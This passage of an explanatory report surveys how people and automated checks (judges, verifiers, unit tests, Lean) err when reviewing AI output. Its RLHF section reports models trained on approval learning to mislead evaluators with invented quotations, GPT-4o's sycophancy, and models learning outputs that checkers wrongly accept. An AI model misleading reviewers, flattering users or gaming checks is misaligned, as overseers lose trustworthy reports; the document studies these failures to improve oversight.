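Schroeder and colleagues also gave each annotator two planted questions, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answer. Annotators failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between the aided and unaided groups. Such easy questions can identify annotators who are not reading, but they did not reveal the anchoring. A project would have to plant plausible wrong suggestions to measure anchoring, preferably mistakes the model has actually made.

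Seeing a model's suggested labels did appear to save annotators time in a smaller study. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators marked which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to short Polish texts. They first corrected a model's labels on 40 texts and later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Labelling without the answers took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers showed the model's labels for the remaining 160 texts.

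The form of the task may explain the different results. Correcting a few of 24 completed answers takes less work than filling in all 24, whereas most of Schroeder and colleagues' aided annotators had to read the suggestions and still enter every label themselves. The Polish study was also uncontrolled, and two annotators are too few to show how much time other people would save. In its final comparison, the annotators' labels matched the model's slightly better (0.82 and 0.80 on a measure of agreement about which labels apply) than they matched each other's (0.79). Anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could a model whose labels fall between the two annotators'.

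The usual remedy is a blind first judgement, in which reviewers record their own answer before seeing the model's and can then revise theirs. Gao and colleagues showed annotators the model's output only after the annotators had decided for themselves. If this adds 50% to the time for each judgement, the imaginary crowd project would pay about eight cents more per comment.

A quicker option is to have reviewers answer a random tenth of the items without seeing the model's answer, which would add about 5% to their time. If they chose the model's answer on 60% of these blind items and accepted it on 85% of the others, seeing the answer would account for roughly 25 percentage points of the acceptance rate. A household robot should use blind questions only occasionally, because the instructor has to say where the mug goes instead of answering yes or no to the robot's proposal.

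### Omissions in routine work

Annotators may miss many correct labels even if they rarely apply a wrong one. Duolingo's language experts had labelled about 195,000 short texts in large batches over a long period. Gao and colleagues had trained annotators relabel up to 3,000 of these under more detailed guidelines, and a senior expert audited the results. Measured against the new labels, the old ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, meaning more than 90% of the labels applied were right. Recall, the share of true cases the experts had found, was often only about 0.5 and was above 0.8 only for male and female speakers.

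Overall accuracy can hide omissions of this size. If 10 of 100 texts have a vegetarian speaker, an annotator who misses five of them and makes no other mistake still labels 95 texts correctly. Precision is 100% and kappa with the true labels is a respectable 0.64, even though the annotator missed half of the vegetarian speakers.

The study probably overstates the omissions across the whole collection, for two reasons. The researchers wanted to find errors, so they chose about twice as many texts on which a model disagreed with the old label as texts on which it agreed. The new guidelines also broadened some definitions. For example, adult topics originally meant things like alcohol and having a spouse, and later included jobs, money and civic duties. An annotator who left a text about a salary unmarked may have been following the original instructions.

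A model can help by searching the items that people left blank. In this study, it found texts that the annotators had overlooked, including one in Italian that meant "This doesn't look vegetarian!" It also made errors, such as marking speakers as parents because they had mentioned somebody else's mother. So a person should first judge the items without the model, then check what it finds.

The values of r and s do not capture omissions when a reviewer only confirms what a model proposes. An instructor could answer every question about a list of goals correctly without noticing that it left out closing the fridge. Asking whether anything is missing adds one question at the end. Researchers can test this check by removing a necessary item from some lists and counting how often people notice.

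### Mistakes by careful annotators

Training reduces mistakes, but even trained annotators make many on difficult items. Recent evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The original labels in its standard test set of 50,000 images date from 2012 and came largely from crowdworkers with little training. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all the images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

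In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested their new labels on 2,972 difficult images. Annotators reviewed each image again with four sets of labels: the original, their own team's new ones, GPT-4o's and another model's. They were not told where each set came from, so they had no reason to defend their own work. They replaced the team's answer with GPT-4o's, or added GPT-4o's to it, in 52.6% of the images to which the team had given one label and 49.5% of those to which it had given several.

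The annotators decided that their team's new label had been completely wrong for 50.6% of the images with one label, compared with 8.7% of those with several. Together, that is about 1,050 images, or 3.4% of the 31,250 that the team had labelled by then, not counting mistakes on images outside the difficult set. The annotators also rejected GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases, so accepting it automatically would have replaced many of the team's mistakes with new ones.

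Errors in human labels can also make a model look worse than it is. On the full set of images, GPT-5.4's measured accuracy rose from 72.5% with the old labels to 77.6% with the new ones. Part of that rise comes from more lenient scoring, because a third of the images now have several acceptable answers instead of one.

The team had expected good guidelines and training to be enough, but new difficulties kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The annotators discussed them in a group chat, and the researchers changed the guidelines and definitions as the work went on. The researchers also gave annotators control sets, which are batches used to review their work, and later began having people recheck images under the final rules. Volkov and colleagues recommend combining trained annotators with unattributed suggestions from a model, but they acknowledge that the suggestions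 may still influence people.

More votes would not have corrected some of the mistakes. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. The team identified it by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Reviewers are more likely to catch such errors if the system shows evidence with each proposal. The ImageNet team's annotation tool, for instance, displayed example photographs of each class that a model suggested. Evidence helps less when the question is unclear, as it was for the three reviewers who read the epidemiology abstracts.

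### When a model learns from people's approval

In all these cases, the model's mistakes did not depend on who would check them. This can change when developers train the model on people's approval, because a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one.

In the best-known experiment on this risk, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF, the training method that uses human preferences. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This reward imitated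 the study's human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. After RLHF, people approved more of the output, but it was hardly more often correct. False acceptances rose on all three measures:

| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
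|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward based on judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing arguments, sometimes including invented quotations and statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort does not explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

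A later replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. As a result, the language model could still learn to sound convincing but had no way of learning to answer correctly.

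They repeated the training for one of the three settings, general preferences, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near chance. When they put the shortened passages back, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on other details of the setup. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

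The original study is still evidence that people can become much worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to persuade them, but it is weak evidence that standard training has this effect when the model and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they point out that something similar has happened in a real product.

That product was ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it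 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. More user ratings would not have helped, because the ratings had contributed to the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company added one afterwards. It also decided that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

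Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can amplify a small bias in people's choices. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and annotators prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. By the reward formula for RLHF, agreement then scores about 0.2 points higher than correction. After training, the model would agree 23% of the time with β at 1, and about 40% with β at 5. If annotators preferred agreement in 73% of comparisons, the reward gap would be 1 point, and the model would agree about 40% of the time with β at only 1.

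The researchers also tested existing reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question. The corrections had the higher average reward on most questions, but the replies that agreed scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

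One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with a gap of 0.2 points, a penalty of 0.2 would keep agreement at 20%. This requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief.

Rotating the reviewers may also help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake, but they have not tested this. Rotation could also spread out the effects of a reviewer's state on a given day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this kind of bias, which a reward model could learn in the same way as a preference for agreement. In interactive task learning, however, the instructor usually both writes the prompts and reviews the answers,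 and nobody else can answer questions about the instructor's preferences.

Showing evidence with a proposal is riskier when the model has learned to persuade, because it may invent the evidence. The system should therefore copy quotations directly from the source and run a program's tests itself, instead of showing quotations or test results that the model wrote.

A project also has to measure r again each time the developers retrain the model. Suppose reviewers let through 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If 70% of the programs are right and reviewers accept 95% of those, the old measurement would imply that 88% of accepted programs were right, when the true figure was 82%. The planted errors for the new measurement have to come from the retrained model, because errors from the old model would not reveal the difference.

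## Using automated checks and knowing where they err

Like a human reviewer, an automated check can pass wrong proposals and reject right ones. It costs much less than a reviewer and does not get tired, but running it again usually repeats its mistakes. Some checks also rely on the model whose proposals they are checking. The table starts with the check that relies on that model most.

| Check | What goes in | What it computes | What a pass means |
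|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | The same question, asked several times | The share of replies with the most common answer | The model answers consistently |
| Second model as judge | The question and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer | A verdict or a score | The judge considers the answer right |
| Trained verifier | The answer, after training on labelled examples | A score for how likely it is to be right | The answer resembles those labelled right |
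| Planner or simulator | The goal, the current state and a description of the possible actions | Whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal | The robot can reach the goal, if the description is accurate |
| Unit tests | A program, with sample inputs and expected results | The program's results on those inputs | The program works on those inputs |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Whether every step follows by the rules of logic | The statement, as written, follows from the axioms |

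Planners, tests and proof checkers can catch an error that every language model makes, because they compute the result differently. But they only check a proposal against requirements that someone has written down, such as a goal or an expected output.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. A system might store answers with at least 80% agreement, such as 40 matching replies out of 50, and ask a person about the rest. This assumes that when a model is guessing, its answers will vary.

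Taking the majority answer fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose a household keeps its crackers in the pantry, and the model replies "cupboard" 60% of the time and "pantry" 40%. The majority of 11 replies will be wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 replies about 98% of the time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On a set of difficult science questions with four options each, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong between 28% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the second-largest. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases and was wrong in 48% of those.

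Newer models make fewer mistakes, but many of the remaining ones are consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes putting financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several versions, including paraphrases, translations and versions with irrelevant text added. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that the models answered about nine in ten correctly, but that 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. If 95% of the right answers also scored that high, a system that accepted only answers scoring at least 0.8 would accept about 86 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100. About 7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% without the check.

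Voting across repeated answers can correct a model's occasional slips. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. Taking the majority answer corrected 18 of its roughly 28 errors and introduced no new ones. On a separate test of 77 questions, voting corrected neither of the model's two errors.

Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Weighting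 the votes by the model's confidence did not do significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

Agreement is an even weaker sign of correctness on long tasks. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Disagreement therefore shows which values to check, though a vote often picks the wrong answer. The method in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) saves money by calling a second model only when the samples disagree, so it never checks errors that all the samples share.

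### A second model as judge

A judge, or critic, is a language model that reads the question and the proposed answer and gives a verdict. It often works out its own answer first and compares the two. When it makes the same mistake as the generator, the model that wrote the proposed answer, it passes the wrong answer.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. At that rate, a judge that is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong will pass about 30% of the generator's wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate judge may make fewer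 errors without being more independent of the generator.

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391 = 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation, but human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the same measure.

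Panels of automated judges do better when their members make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, in that case, agreement among independently trained models can identify right answers better than verifiers trained to score each step of the reasoning. Designers will find it hard to predict which judges will differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated judge. Designers should therefore measure how often two judges fail on the same items before paying for both.

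Judging also gets harder as the generator improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models tended to contain contradictions, while those from strong models tended to follow consistently from an early mistake. If the judge accepts 95% of right solutions, its approval triples the odds that the weak model's solution is right but raises the odds for the strong model's solution by only about 14%.

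Judges reject correct answers mostly on hard problems. In the same study, judges rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Often the judge had tried to solve the problem itself and got it wrong.

A judge can become more independent by examining evidence that the generator did not write. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the source files for a task along with its own ten attempts. One copy of the model looked for evidence to settle disagreements between the attempts, and another tried to disprove what all the attempts agreed on. In an illustration, two attempts take a revenue figure from a draft report and a third takes it from the final one, while all three give the currency as dollars. The first copy finds that the final report replaced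 the draft, and the second finds that the currency should be euros.

Choosing the best attempt this way, without changing it, raised average scores on five benchmarks by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 points with Claude Opus 4.8. Letting the model also correct the chosen attempt brought the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A version with access to the files but without the two-part procedure and its written checking instructions achieved only about half of the gain from selection.

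### When the judge sees the system's decision

A judge's score may also depend on what the decision was, not only on whether it was correct. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied entity alignment, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In one pair, one entry was for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other was for the whole film series. The matching system correctly decided that they were different, but a judge gave that decision only 3 out of 10.

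The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. When they reversed only the "match" or "non-match" label, the score moved by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the test. This does not prove bias, because the judges had to score the decision itself, and a good judge should give a right decision and its opposite very different scores. The direction was also mixed, with 17% to 80% of scores moving towards the new label.

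The judges' poor ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones is better evidence of a problem. The probability that a right decision outscored a wrong one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the same models decided whether two entries matched without seeing a label, they separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly for one of the matching systems (0.98 to 1.00). They did much worse on pairs from the other system when the entries had nearly identical names. Hiding the label also changed the task from judging to predicting, so the label may not account for the whole improvement. Still, having the judge commit to an answer before it sees the proposed label takes little effort, and annotation projects use the same precaution against anchoring in people.

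### Trained verifiers and answer checkers

A trained verifier, such as the critic West and colleagues used to filter everyday facts, is a model fitted to examples of right and wrong answers. It learns whatever distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones in those examples, which may include superficial features like length or tone.

The most detailed recent measurements of checker errors come from training language models on mathematics. The model attempts a problem, and a checker compares its final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. Most checkers use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three sets of rules. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected 14% of right answers on average. For example, such rules can fail to recognise that 3 hours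 and 180 minutes are the same. They rejected more right answers on harder problems and from stronger models.

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for other checkers:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Trained reward model, with artificially altered wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
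| Weak model judge, with medical marking criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak model judge, with science marking criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Rules that compare answers usually err by rejecting correct answers, and language models usually err by accepting wrong ones, although the reward model is an exception. The figures for medicine and science measure the judge against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, so they leave out any mistake that the judge and the panel share.

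A checker can use both rules and a model. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and used a small language model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. The combined checker accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. A model trained with it averaged 57.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

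The researchers then trained the checking model on labelled examples. It became more accurate on a fixed test, but the model being trained against it learned to produce patterns that the checking model wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

In training, the number of errors a checker makes matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study in the survey, a model trained with the rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

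### Selecting from many attempts

Generating many proposals and keeping those that pass a check can select for the check's errors, even if the language model is never retrained. Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time, and a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 95 of the 100 right ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 140 answers that pass, 68% are right, even though the verifier classifies 95% of all answers correctly.

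With the same verifier, 95% of the answers that pass are right if the generator is right half of the time, but only 16% are if the generator is right 1% of the time. A verifier that looks reliable on easy questions may therefore be inadequate for hard ones, which need many attempts.

The designer gains most by reducing false acceptance. If the verifier passed every right answer instead of 95% of them, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 68% to 69%. Raising that share to 95% would require the verifier to pass about 0.6% of wrong answers instead of 5%. Requiring answers to pass a second check as well, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would raise the share from 68% to 98%.

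Retrying the same question also raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If the generator cannot answer the question, each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing the verifier, so the chance that at least one passes is 23% after 5 attempts and 64% after 20. If the verifier always makes the same mistake about a given answer, only different answers count as attempts. A household robot should therefore stop after a few failures and ask its instructor.

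### Planners, simulators and an agent without a supervisor

A planner needs a goal, the current state of the room and a description of every action, including what must be true before it and what changes after it. A simulator carries out the actions in a virtual room and reports the result. Both can reject a goal that the robot cannot reach.

Planners used as checks wrongly reject a goal when their description of the room is missing something, as happened when STARS did not recognise a cabinet, and wrongly accept one when the description omits an obstacle, such as a full shelf. Published error rates for planners used in this way are scarce, and a rate measured in one kitchen would be of little use for another, because the rate depends on how well the description fits the room.

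An early attempt to do without a human supervisor combined a simulator with several other checks. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4 write general rules for a simulated kitchen robot, each with a condition and an action. For example, if the robot has to find an object and knows where it is, it should go there. Three mechanisms took the place of a person who would correct the rules:

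1. The agent replayed each new rule on the situation that had prompted it. If the rule's condition did not hold there, something was wrong, usually a mistake in how the code referred to the agent's knowledge.
2. A critic model reviewed the rules for each type of task. It described what finishing the task meant, and it could rewrite or remove rules, for instance because their conditions were too narrow.
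3. The agent learned a utility for each rule. Whenever it decided that it had finished a task, it credited the rules on the shortest path to that point with 0.95^n, where n is the number of steps remaining, and averaged this credit over the times it had used the rule.

When several rules applied, the agent chose each with a probability proportional to e^U, where U is the rule's utility. If one rule had a utility of 0.9 and another 0.3, the agent would choose the first about 65% of the time. When it detected a loop, it requested another action from GPT-4.

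After practising in one kitchen, the agent had 27 rules. Zhu and Simmons then tested it in another kitchen against an agent that asked GPT-4 about every action:

| Task | Completed with rules | Completed by asking every time | Tokens per trial with rules | Tokens per trial, asking every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 917 | 54,754 |
| Slice an object | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 | 102,807 |
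| Clear the countertops | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 | 18,925 |

The one failure happened because GPT-4 treated a mug and a cup as the same thing and ended the search early. The agent with rules still needed GPT-4's help in three searches, all for objects that were not in the kitchen. It also took longer to clear the countertops, averaging 7.5 steps instead of 5.1, because one of its rules had it put each object in a separate empty cabinet.

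These results show that an agent can learn workable skills without a person approving each rule. People still chose the types of task and their order, but they did not tell the agent what counted as finishing a task. The agent credited itself whenever it decided it was done, so a rule that stopped too early could receive a high utility. The agent also stored and reused facts from GPT-4, such as where eggs usually go, but nothing outside the model tested them.

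The agent also had no information about what a household would want. Zhu and Simmons counted an object as cleared if the agent had moved it off the countertop, so putting a mug in any cabinet was a success. They also expected considerable difficulty in transferring the method to a physical robot, since the simulator handled movement and grasping through a simple set of commands.

### Tests that reject good work and pass bad work

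A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The outcome does not depend on which model wrote the program or how convincing its explanation is. A wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs that nobody tested. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in a popular set of programming problems eightyfold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%.

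Repeated attempts make such gaps easier to find. In another study from the survey, a program looked for incorrect changes to real software that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected and ran the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task independently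 and found 249 broken tasks, or 34%.

Some tests rejected working solutions because they required code details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions omitted requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete work. The engineers identified low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so automated review may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

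OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and no longer recommends the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Tests written by a language model can also be wrong. In the study that searched for incorrect changes, 62% of the model-written tests intended to repair the benchmark were defective and rejected the reference solution. A model that writes both a program and its tests may also misread the instructions the same way both times, so that the incorrect program passes.

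### Proof checkers and the statement they check

A proof checker works on statements in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the kernel has a bug, it does not accept an invalid proof, however persuasive the argument looks to a person. If a proof contains a gap, the kernel rejects it even when the statement is true.

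Most of the remaining risk lies in translating ordinary language into the formal statement. A mistake here can make the statement vacuous, meaning it is true only because its condition can never hold. For example, a one-armed robot automatically obeys a rule about what to do while holding two knives. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five sets of Lean problems that reported 4,833 faults, including vacuous statements, statements impossible to prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. The auditors proved 398 of these faults mechanically.

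Automating the translation often means relying on a model judge again. In *TheoremForge* (2026), a panel of language models decided whether each formal statement matched the original mathematical problem. For Gemini 3 Pro's translations, 36% of problems passed if one judge's approval was enough, but only 16% if all the judges had to approve. The kernel could not show which figure was more accurate, because it does not compare the formal statement with the original problem. A person who knows what the problem means can check the formal statement once, and the kernel can then check any number of proofs of it.

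## People and automated checks compared on the same outputs

Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare because one study's outputs may be easier to judge than another's. When people and a program check the same outputs, any difference in their results has to come from what they check for, the information they have or how thoroughly they check. Researchers have made such comparisons for mathematical proofs, software, permission requests and professional documents. In some, people caught errors that the program missed, and in others the program caught far more errors than people did.

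### Proofs and the statements they prove

A proof checker such as Lean can check a formal proof, but people must judge whether the formal statement is the right one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 therefore needed both kinds of check.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and written as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without a break would need 197 days to read it.

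The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds: the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and the proof was valid. Programs could establish the last three, but confirming that the statement was correct depended on people's understanding of mathematics.

People had done that work long before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. It was more than a year older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

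The remaining risk was that Alpöge's code proved something slightly different from the intended statement. Lean's language reference describes how to rule this out. Someone writes the statement in a separate file. A program called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through Lean's kernel and checks that the theorem matches the statement in the file. The communities did this, and a second, independent tool gave the same result.

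Several checkers written by different programmers also accepted the proof, which guarded against faults in Lean itself. Lean had previously had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of the checkers took less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on another university's servers and found no errors. He also published an explanation of why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which none of the programs could supply.

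Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but the two-line version also allows zero. That makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean still compiles it. People would discover this mistake when they failed to prove the theorem, but they wouldn't discover a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove this way.

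Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. When the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

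Sometimes the code proves something weaker than the main result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38, or one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems, but readers could have assumed it did.

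According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier project's system had resolved and found no mistakes in how the project had formalised them. With only 44 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. *OEIS Open* says it is likely that at least some of its own formal conjectures are wrong.

### Right answers to the wrong question

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often a valid argument misses the intended question. In December 2025, their team at Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads arguments in ordinary language, and this verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

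| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The automated verifier passed about two flawed arguments for every valid one. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected the flawed ones, but at the time too little of the research literature had been formalized for Aletheia to write many of its answers in Lean.

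A proof checker would not have caught the 50 answers to unintended problems. If Aletheia had written all 63 valid answers in Lean, stating each problem as it had interpreted it, Lean's kernel would have accepted all of them, even though only 21% answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

Most of these misreadings occurred because the researchers had not given Aletheia the database's definitions, so it often chose another accepted meaning of a technical term. A page of conventions might have prevented many of the errors, just as three sentences of context corrected most of the kitchen robot's. Other problems contained mistakes that made them too easy. In one case, the database had accurately copied a mistake from Erdős's own paper.

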